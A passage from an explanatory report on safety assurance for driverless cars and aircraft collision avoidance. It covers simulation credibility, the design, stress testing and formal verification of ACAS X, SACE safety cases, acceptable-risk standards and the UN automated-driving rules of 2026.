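Such comparisons remain rare partly because they take so much work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. The October 2026 Michigan study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used more precise equipment. Each test with a dummy began when the dummy's distance and speed relative to the car matched the planned case. But the researchers presented the track runs as demonstrations after their large simulation of Autoware, so the runs don't measure how often simulation and track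 results agree.

Comparing two simulators is a cheaper check. *SimFusion* (2026) reports that a fast simulator and a more detailed one gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3 percent for the research planner FrenetiX. Most of these agreements were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios, so they disagreed more than ten times as often as they agreed on a failure. The researchers could often predict from a scenario's description whether the simulators would agree, so a developer can reserve the detailed simulator for scenarios where the two might disagree.

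Two simulators can agree and both be wrong, for example if they use the same tyre model. Comparing their results is therefore more useful for finding doubtful results than for confirming good ones.

### Carrying model errors into the conclusion

No simulator is accurate in every respect, so engineers assess whether a simulator is credible enough for a particular claim. They compare each of its models with measurements, state the conditions in which the comparison holds, and work out how much the remaining error could change the result. For example, a lidar model checked only in dry weather and light rain cannot support a claim about fog.

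The range of use also limits what an assessment proves. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the virtual tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, follow a set procedure and allow idealised perception. A good result is therefore evidence of how the car responds to what it detects, but not of whether it would detect a pedestrian in the rain.

Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, compare five existing ways of assessing models, including a NASA standard, European rules for driverless vehicles, and the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which rates a model on criteria such as its physics, the correctness of its code, its agreement with measurements and its uncertainty. They find that the approaches share two weaknesses. Assessors rely largely on what a model's makers report, and they assess each model separately, although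 a simulator combines many.

Even if every model in a simulator is credible, the whole may not be, because acceptable errors can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a simulated car travels at 15 metres per second, detects a pedestrian 24 metres ahead, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared. It stops 2.2 metres short. Each model has a small error that makes the real car do slightly worse:

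| Difference in the real car | Distance left after stopping |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 m |
| Detects the pedestrian 1 metre later | 1.2 m |
| Reacts 0.05 seconds later | 1.4 m |
| Brakes at 6.2 m/s² | 1.4 m |
| All three | None: impact at about 2 m/s |

A team that checked the sensor, timing and brake models separately would approve all three. It still has to examine their errors in combination. Independent errors would seldom all reach their limits at once, but rain can delay detection and weaken braking at the same time.

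Barbedienne and colleagues suggest asking how strongly each model affects the result that matters, as well as whether the model is good in itself. Sensitivity analysis measures this effect by changing inputs and observing the result. The simplest form starts from a single scenario and makes one small change to each input, but this can miss sudden changes in the result. For example, a car may still pass safely in front of a pedestrian who steps out 0.1 seconds earlier, but might hit one who steps out half a second earlier.

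The Morris method reduces this problem by repeating the small changes from many different starting points. With *p* inputs and *r* starting points, it takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs, so 10 inputs and 20 starting points take 220 runs. An input with a large average effect deserves the most careful validation. An input whose effect varies greatly between starting points may be interacting with other inputs or have a threshold.

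These methods measure the influence of individual inputs, which does not always show the influence of a whole model. Barbedienne and colleagues also note that suppliers often deliver models in compiled form to protect their designs. The carmaker can run these models but not inspect them, and may lack measurements of the complete system to compare with the assembled simulation.

Where a developer does have matched runs from a track, they can correct the simulated average. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method called Sim2Val that uses control variates, a statistical technique for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones. In its simplest form:

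corrected average = track average + (average of all simulations − average of the matched simulations)

Suppose the car's average distance from a pedestrian is 2.1 metres in 50 track runs, 2.4 metres in simulations of the same 50 cases, and 2.0 metres across 10,000 simulated cases. The simulations of the 50 cases overestimate the average distance by 0.3 metres, so the corrected average for the 10,000 cases is 1.7 metres. If the track and simulated distances have a correlation of 0.9, the best version of this correction cuts the uncertainty from the small number of track runs by more than half. With a correlation of 0.3, it cuts it by only about 5 percent. The 50 cases must also be representative of all 10,000, which they would not be if engineers had picked them because they looked dangerous.

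When simulation error could turn a pass into a failure, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend treating the result as unresolved. Developers can then use their limited track time for those cases. They also have to reconsider earlier comparisons whenever they retrain the driving software, replace a sensor model or update the simulator. Repeating every comparison would be very expensive, but researchers have yet to establish how many important changes a developer would miss by repeating only some.

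## Collision avoidance between aircraft as a complete example

Large airliners carry a system that warns the pilots when another aircraft comes too close and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. Development of the newest such system, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), has covered every stage from sensing and prediction to simulation and an approved standard. In airliners it only gives advice, which the pilots carry out.

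ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which US law required after collisions over California in 1978 and 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the present collision rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. TCAS and better air traffic control both contributed to this decline.

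TCAS predicts the paths of both aircraft by extending them in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close, it calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more room, and picks the gentlest instruction that leaves enough. This works badly when an aircraft departs from the predicted path. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's order to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew.

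TCAS also alerts pilots unnecessarily. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts in US monitoring data came during normal operations. The many rules in TCAS interact, so changing them is slow, and one update with only a few changes took nearly six years.

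### Calculating the advice in advance

The designers of ACAS X replaced most of these rules with a table of numbers. They first modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. For vertical advice, the state consists of five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. The model assigns random vertical accelerations to the other aircraft, called the intruder, and random reaction times to the pilots.

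The designers then set penalties. A near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically, has a large penalty. Issuing an alert has a small one, as does strengthening or reversing earlier advice. The best advice in any state is the one with the lowest expected total penalty.

A method called dynamic programming finds this advice by starting at the moment when the aircraft pass and working backwards. Suppose the only choices are to hold level or to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which gains 250 feet in ten seconds. In each ten-second step, the intruder stays level with a probability of 60 percent, climbs 250 feet with a probability of 20 percent and descends 250 feet with a probability of 20 percent. A near collision costs 100 and each step of climbing costs 5. Ten seconds before the aircraft pass, the expected costs are:

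| Height above the intruder | Hold level | Climb | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 60 | 25 | Climb |
| 250 feet | 20 | 5 | Climb |
| 500 feet | 0 | 5 | Hold level |

For the previous step, twenty seconds before the aircraft pass, the software assumes that the system will follow the best advice in the table afterwards. From 250 feet above the intruder, the costs are:

Hold level: 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

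Climb: 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 6

The aircraft should therefore climb at once. If each step of climbing cost 12 instead of 5, the expected cost would be 13.6 for holding level and 14.4 for climbing, so waiting would be better. Waiting spares the pilots an alert in the 20 percent of cases where the intruder moves away, but it leads to a near collision in 4 percent of cases, whereas climbing at once leads to none. The costs determine how much risk the system accepts to avoid needless alerts.

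The real calculation covers up to 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Some of the table's advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, it can recommend waiting when an intruder is at almost the same height but still far away, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher.

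### Uncertain positions and coordinated manoeuvres

Once a second, ACAS X uses its sensor readings to estimate the state as a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability. It then looks up the cost of each action in each possible state and averages these costs using the weights.

In the example above, suppose that ten seconds before passing, the aircraft has a 70 percent chance of being 500 feet above the intruder and a 30 percent chance of being 250 feet above it. Holding level has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and climbing has a cost of 5, so the system advises a climb. It would advise holding level if it considered only the more probable height. TCAS uses only a single estimate of the state.

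The table accounts for uncertainty about the future, and the weighted states for uncertainty about the present. ACAS X handles other requirements, such as not advising a descent close to the ground, by adding further penalties during the flight.

Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their systems exchange messages. Katz and colleagues explain that the aircraft with the lower identification number chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft's system then adds a large penalty to every action that would violate this instruction. ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS because aircraft with either system will fly in the same airspace for many years.

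### Encounter models and the comparison with TCAS

To test the system, engineers needed realistic encounters, which an encounter model generates in the proportions in which they occur. The US model used for ACAS X is based on nine months of radar recordings covering much of the country. It consists of two Bayesian networks, one for how an encounter starts and one for how each aircraft's motion changes from one moment to the next. When controllers are guiding the aircraft, the model generates both paths together, because a controller's instructions affect both. It independently generates the paths of aircraft that fly by sight.

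Engineers count near collisions instead of actual collisions, and estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions leads to a collision. The risk ratio is the number of near collisions with the avoidance system divided by the number without it. In millions of simulated encounters, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for ACAS X, a reduction of 59 percent. They report the reduction in alerts as 50 percent in one place and 59 percent in another.

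These results came after fifteen months of tuning. The first of nine versions reversed its advice almost five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds. The table was optimal for the penalties the designers had chosen, but they had set the penalty for reversals too low. They raised it and ruled out a second reversal. Tuning could not fix the excess alerts on parallel runway approaches. An early version issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS there because the model of the airspace did not include such approaches. The designers made a separate table for them, called ACAS Xo.

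Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reprint later figures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator:

| Test encounters | Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million from the US model | Near collisions | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| 75 million from a second set | Near collisions | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| 100,000 from a much more dangerous set | Near collisions | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |
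| 293,101 from US monitoring data | Alerts | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| 293,101 from US monitoring data | Reversals | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The safety gain on the US model is much smaller here than in 2013. The software had changed, and the test conditions may have changed too, so the difference has no single obvious cause. The later figures better represent the system that regulators approved. ACAS X clearly alerts less often, but the monitoring data come from encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They exclude encounters where only ACAS X would alert, so they may overstate the reduction.

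### Adaptive stress testing

Average rates don't show how the remaining near collisions happen. Lee and colleagues therefore searched for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in one, using adaptive stress testing:

1. They place two or three aircraft with ACAS X in a simulator, in positions likely to lead to a near collision.
2. At each step, the search software chooses a random seed, a number that determines what the simulated pilots do next when they are not following advice.
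3. The simulator returns the probability of those actions, and the software adds its logarithm to a running score.
4. If the run ends in a near collision, the score rises by a fixed amount. Otherwise it falls by the closest distance between the aircraft, which shows the software whether it is getting nearer to a failure.
5. The software records the scores in a tree of choices. It returns most often to branches with high scores but also tries neglected ones.
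6. After one or two thousand rounds, it reports the sequence with the highest score. Engineers can replay it from the seeds.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in a near collision gets the highest score. For instance, three actions with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001. Two ordinary actions at 0.9 and one extreme action at 0.0001 have a combined probability of about 0.00008, so the first sequence scores higher. If the score ignored probability, the search could always produce a failure by making a pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment. The seeds also let the researchers test the finished ACAS X program without seeing its internal workings.

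The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while ordinary random simulation found none with the same computing time. In several, the aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot who then climbed as advised started from below the other aircraft. Others involved sharp turns, very fast climbs or pilots who first moved against the advice. Lee and colleagues judged most of these cases extremely rare in practice. Both the starting positions and the search favoured failures, so the 18 percent is not an accident rate.

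With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. One type of near collision exposed a weakness in the coordination messages, which pass between two aircraft at a time. An aircraft that receives "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from the other is supposed to stay level while the other two move around it. In rare cases, all three receive contradictory messages and stay level. The developers already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

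Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS by searching for encounters that only one of them failed to resolve. Among 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 that led to near collisions only with ACAS X and 22 that did so only with TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it alerts later, which is also how it avoids many needless alerts. All these searches used prototypes, perfect sensor readings and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so they could not find failures that start with a sensor error or a pilot who ignores the advice.

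### Checking the table against a mathematical proof

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived a safe region for each piece of advice, which contains all the positions and speeds from which following that advice prevents a near collision. They used a theorem prover to confirm that the regions are correct, then compared them with the advice stored at each of about 649 billion combinations of values in a prototype's tables.

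With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3 percent of the combinations, or 15 billion, were counterexamples, meaning the table's advice was outside its safe region but other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7 percent include cases where no available advice could guarantee safety. Neither figure measures how often pilots would receive bad advice, since the tables give rare and common situations equal weight.

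In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, and 10 seconds later they meet horizontally, about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains another 155 feet while the intruder drops about 1,110, which leaves them only 66 feet apart vertically. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, which the developers began improving.

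Many of the other counterexamples were less worrying. The proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, but ACAS X can correct it a second later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for one later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot was assumed to react.

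The proof also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line and that ACAS X knows its exact position. It covers the values stored in the tables, but not the values the system calculates between them or the costs it adds in flight. Stress testing allows much more realistic flying but can miss failures. The development team used both and turned many of the counterexamples into new simulation tests.

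### Approval and the versions for other aircraft

Before approval, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, and airline pilots used the system on ordinary flights across the United States for nine months. Both trials led to changes. RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in September 2018. The standard includes the program code as well as performance requirements, so manufacturers do not have to interpret a description of the logic. The FAA has issued the technical order that lets manufacturers build approved Xa and Xo units.

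*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists three further versions: Xu for large drones, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and air taxis. Many of these aircraft cannot climb as fast as an airliner, so their systems can also advise turns. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs or descents because two aircraft should turn the same way when they meet head-on, but in opposite directions when one overtakes the other. Xu therefore has a second table for choosing the coordination message.

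In October 2025, Katz and colleagues described Xr as still to come. They thought the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington, D.C., in which TCAS worked as intended, showed the need for it. Drones still lack a settled way to return safely to their route after avoiding another aircraft, a task that pilots perform in airliners. The 2013 plans included Xp, a low-cost version for small private aircraft, but Katz and colleagues do not mention it among the current versions. They report that these aircraft still have no widely used collision avoidance system and collide about once in 4 million flight hours in the United States, 160 times as often as jet airliners.

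### What carries over to roads

ACAS X can use a table because it usually has to consider only one intruder. A second intruder, with 45 possible heights, 25 vertical speeds and 40 possible times, would multiply the table's 10 million states by 45,000, to 450 billion. ACAS X avoids this by looking up each intruder separately and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. That is reasonable in open sky, where a third aircraft is rare, but a car at a city junction may have to consider ten road users who also react to one another.

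Aircraft also cooperate in ways that road users do not. Most aircraft near an airliner carry transponders, which report their identity and height by radio, so ACAS X does not have to work out from a camera image whether an object is an aircraft. Two equipped aircraft can also coordinate which one climbs. A car can't rely on a cyclist to receive an instruction and respond within five seconds, as a trained pilot would.

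Encounter models depend on recorded encounters, and radar had been recording the same kinds of aircraft under the same procedures across a whole country for months. Road researchers are building similar models, but streets and road users' habits vary much more from place to place. Katz and colleagues note that even in aviation, engineers have to rely on expert judgement for new types of aircraft that have hardly flown.

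The narrow task also helped. ACAS X chooses among fewer than twenty pieces of advice, acts only in the last minute before a possible collision and leaves the rest of the flight to the pilots and controllers. A driverless car has to do all the driving. The closest equivalent on roads is a separate safety layer that intervenes only when a collision threatens. Developers could optimise and check such a layer in much the same way.

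The testing methods transfer to driving more easily than the table does. Researchers have already used adaptive stress testing on driving software, and side-by-side searches could show where a software update is worse than the version it replaces. Road regulators could also copy aviation's monitoring. Every time TCAS or ACAS X instructs a pilot to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a report, which lets regulators and researchers look for faults without waiting for an accident.

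## The safety case and the rules for approval

The standard for ACAS X includes the program code, so a manufacturer can show that its unit is acceptable largely by showing that it follows the standard. No standard contains the code for a driverless car, so each developer has to argue that its own design is safe. The developer makes this argument in a safety case, which combines evidence from simulations, track tests, proofs and road driving, each covering a different part of the question.

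### From the top claim down to the evidence

The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, known as SACE and updated in July 2026, gives developers a template for a safety case. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers divide this claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly.

They first separate operation inside the operational design domain (ODD) from operation outside it. Inside the ODD, they have to show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and that the system handles each one. For this they write a safe operating concept, which consists mainly of requirements for the behavior of the whole system. For the car that enters a roundabout in front of a cyclist, the concept might require the car to wait whenever a cyclist could reach the entry before the car has cleared it.

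Engineers then translate each requirement into requirements for the parts of the system. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to clear the entry and its software needs half a second to process an image. If cyclists ride at up to 6 metres per second, the cameras must detect them from 27 metres away. But if some electric bicycles reach 9 metres per second, the cameras must detect them from 40.5 metres. Cameras built to the 27-metre requirement could pass every test of it, and the car could still pull out in front of an electric bicycle. SACE therefore requires an argument at every level that the detailed requirements preserve the purpose of those above them, and that engineers have dealt with any new failures the design introduces.

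Developers must show that the system recognises when it is leaving its ODD, crosses the boundary safely and has a strategy for limiting the risk afterwards. Handing control to a person is one such strategy, but Hawkins and colleagues list several ways it can go wrong. Operators who rarely drive lose their skills and then have to take over in the most difficult situations. They may also misunderstand what the system is doing and override a safe action, or be unsure who is in control.

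SACE also marks points where developers must give reasons to believe a key part of the argument. For example, they must argue separately that their list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough.

### Where a simulation result fits

Suppose a developer simulates 3,000 roundabout entries with cyclists, and the car never hits one. If the runs are a fair sample of the entries the car will make, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it would hit a cyclist in fewer than one in 1,000. To use this result in the safety case, the developer has to support several further claims:

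| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The car passed the tests | The simulator checked for collisions too rarely and missed one |
| The tests were sufficient | No run included a cyclist without lights at night |
| The team carried them out in a trustworthy way | Engineers discarded failed runs as simulator faults without recording why |
| The test platform represents the real system | The real cameras detect cyclists 5 metres later than the simulated ones |

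Hawkins and colleagues judge whether the tests were sufficient by checking coverage of each safety requirement, the features of the ODD and their combinations, the expected scenarios, and edge cases. A log must record who did what and when, and how the team fixed any problems. Comparisons with real measurements, such as those from repeated runs on a track, provide evidence that the platform is representative.

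Even then, the result shows only that the car meets one requirement. The developer still has to show that the requirement prevents the collision, that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough, and that the ODD describes the streets in enough detail. If a reviewer were 95 percent sure of each of these seven claims, and the claims were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 70 percent. If one were false, the car might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

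A developer who relies on a mathematical proof must also argue that the proved property captures the purpose of the requirement, and that the model represents the real system and its surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues advise combining proofs with tests.

### What SACE leaves out

The top claim covers the system's whole life, but the SACE process covers only the work before deployment, so monitoring, maintenance and software updates need further arguments. SACE also concerns a single autonomous system. It requires developers to consider how that system interacts with other agents, including other autonomous systems, but does not address the added risks when several systems collaborate. A safety argument about one car might not reveal that a power cut could leave hundreds of cars waiting for the same remote assistants.

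Hawkins and colleagues recommend reading SACE alongside other guidance, such as UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, led its drafting. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address, including maintenance and changes after release, and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Its long list of prompts can remind developers of hazards they had overlooked, but developers can also work through the list mechanically.

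### How safe is safe enough

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, because it depends on law, ethics and how people perceive risk. Hawkins and colleagues note that people may not tolerate the same risk from a machine as from a human driver. They also note that the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are not the passengers and other road users who bear it. Developers should therefore record and communicate the basis for that judgement.

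One widely used standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would consider unacceptable in the circumstances. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, uses this standard in its framework for automated vehicles. Its list of possible harms includes collisions, injuries from hard braking or a moving door, fires, and medical emergencies on board. The standard can cover almost any danger, but it sets no numerical limit, so two reviewers can disagree about whether the same car meets it.

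A second standard requires the car to be safer than human drivers on average, which gives a number to compare. A stricter version requires it to be no worse for any group of people or class of situation. These invented figures show how the two can conflict:

| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 30 |
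| **Total** | 100 | 70 |

The automated cars cause 30 percent fewer serious injuries in total but injure 50 percent more pedestrians and cyclists. They meet the standard based on the average and fail the stricter one.

Koopman has argued in several works, including the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), that a good average is not enough. It can shift risk onto vulnerable people, as in the table, and it can excuse careless driving. A person who runs a red light is still to blame even if their record is better than average, and Koopman wants the law to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care. Koopman adds that developers cannot know the average before release, because fatal crashes are too rare to measure in testing.

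The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, compared policies for introducing automated cars across many possible futures. Over the long term, allowing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. This is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but it depends on knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer. RAND had earlier calculated that showing this would take billions of miles of driving.

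A safe car can also fail the stricter standard by chance. Suppose an automated car is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a regulator tests each group separately with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that the car will appear worse than human drivers for at least one group. A regulator can reduce this risk by choosing a few important groups in advance and investigating a bad result before acting on it. This would still protect pedestrians in the example.

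The choice of human driver for comparison also matters, because average crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In 2022, Waymo's researchers placed a simulated driver, who was unimpaired and always watched the road, in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes. This driver avoided 62.5 percent of them, and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. Waymo chose both the driver model and the cases, but the result suggests that a car could be safer than the average driver and still much less safe than an attentive one.

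### Waymo's criteria for releasing software

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo considers, instead of one average, before it approves a new version of its driving software. They include the predicted risk of collisions, tests of collision avoidance, compliance with traffic rules, interactions with vulnerable road users, cybersecurity, and how often the cars obstruct traffic.

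This partly answers Koopman's objections, because reviewers can see a weakness around cyclists even when the predicted collision rate is low. The criterion for obstructing traffic also covers a problem that a count of injuries would miss. However, the paper explains the methods without publishing Waymo's numerical thresholds, so outsiders can check whether Waymo considers the right subjects, but not how strict it is. Waymo's own staff also decide whether to approve a release, and they are under commercial pressure to do so.

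### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with closely matching technical requirements. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules centre on a safety case and do not set a single performance figure. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, who worked on the rules, calls this a departure from traditional vehicle regulation.

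The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control safety from design to retirement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that these systems must be audited. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes draft guidance under which the authority checks that the company's safety policy covers its principles, organisation and evidence of commitment. Such an audit is meant to find weaknesses like the one investigators found at Uber, where poor oversight of operators contributed to the Tempe crash. But auditors can more easily confirm that a policy exists than that employees follow it when a deadline is close.

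The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and the proposed guidance does not recommend any one method over others. One company might therefore simulate an attentive driver while another uses crash statistics, which would make their safety cases hard to compare.

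Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that each kind of test is credible. An amendment adopted with the global text also requires them, in paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A toolchain is the set of programs that produce a simulated test, such as models of the road, the sensors and the car.

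This duty lets assessors reject any simulated result that falls outside the documented scope. But the manufacturer can list only the limitations it knows about, so it will omit any that nobody has noticed, such as simulated drivers that brake too readily.

Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that would base the choice of test scenarios on the driving function, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. Any simulated test would have to stay within the toolchain's capabilities. An assessor who selects scenarios only from the safety case may miss the hazards that the manufacturer missed.

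After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences. The vehicles must also record safety data, including images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, such a recording, timed from the car's impact, would have shown most of the dragging but not the final stop, which came 8.8 seconds after the impact.

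Even basic definitions in the rules have been hard to settle. The rules list animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 experts could not agree whether animals should count as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision.

### Legal status in the main markets

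The two sets of rules have different legal effects:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | An authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval | Each country decides how to put the rules into its own law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June 2026, but with no direct effect on manufacturers |

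Under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. It does not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

GlobalAutoRegs records that twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A vote in favour does not oblige a country to adopt the rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin its national process, and can give written notice if it finds it cannot incorporate the regulation.

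European Union law already provides for type approval of fully automated vehicles. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management system and simulation results, and receive data from vehicles in use. Khastgir expects Britain, which is preparing for trials of automated passenger services, to be one of the first countries to put the UN rules into practice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has national rules that are based on a draft of the global regulation but are more detailed. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report that Canada will probably update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

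Under the United States' system of self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards and can then sell it without government approval. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but do not test how well software drives. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and require recalls. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation.

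Self-certification avoids long waits for approval and leaves responsibility clearly with the manufacturer. But no federal official has to read the safety case before the car carries passengers, so the regulator may first learn of a flaw from a crash. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles but withdrew it in 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. The agency also proposed changing its brake standard to suit cars without pedals.

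The United States could still adopt the content of the UN rules without type approval. MEMA (2026), an association of vehicle suppliers, points out that NHTSA did this with an earlier global regulation in 2024, by adding the performance requirements to its own standards and keeping self-certification. This would be harder for automated driving. A manufacturer can certify the result of a fixed test, but someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing, and under self-certification that would be the company that wrote it.

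### Confirmation bias and the treatment of doubt

Leveson (2011) argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show its car is safe will naturally collect successful tests. Leveson wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

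In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

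Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that an independent, qualified person review the hazardous scenarios, and that developers compare their list of operating scenarios with data from systems in use. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to examine the work properly. Besides independence, a reviewer needs access to the raw evidence, time to study it and the power to delay a release.

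Another answer is Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. Engineers include in the safety argument possible reasons why a claim could be false, called defeaters, and try to resolve each one. For example, if a developer claims that its simulator represents the real car, a reviewer might object that the simulated brakes work too well on wet leaves. The developer can measure braking on wet leaves, correct the model, or restrict the claim to clean roads. If the objection remains unresolved, anyone who approves the car can see what risk they are accepting.

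Because this method changes what engineers look for, it counters confirmation bias more directly than a review at the end. But it still depends on somebody thinking of the right objection. Attempts to express the remaining doubt as a single number have not worked well either. In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods and found that each could give implausible results, such as high confidence despite a serious gap in the evidence.

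Under the UN rules, the approval authority can act as an independent critic of a safety case, but it does not yet have agreed guidance on how to judge one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting that guidance. In October 2026, the European Commission also listed testing a safety case's suitability among the matters needing further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Until regulators settle these questions, two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

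## What operation on public roads has shown

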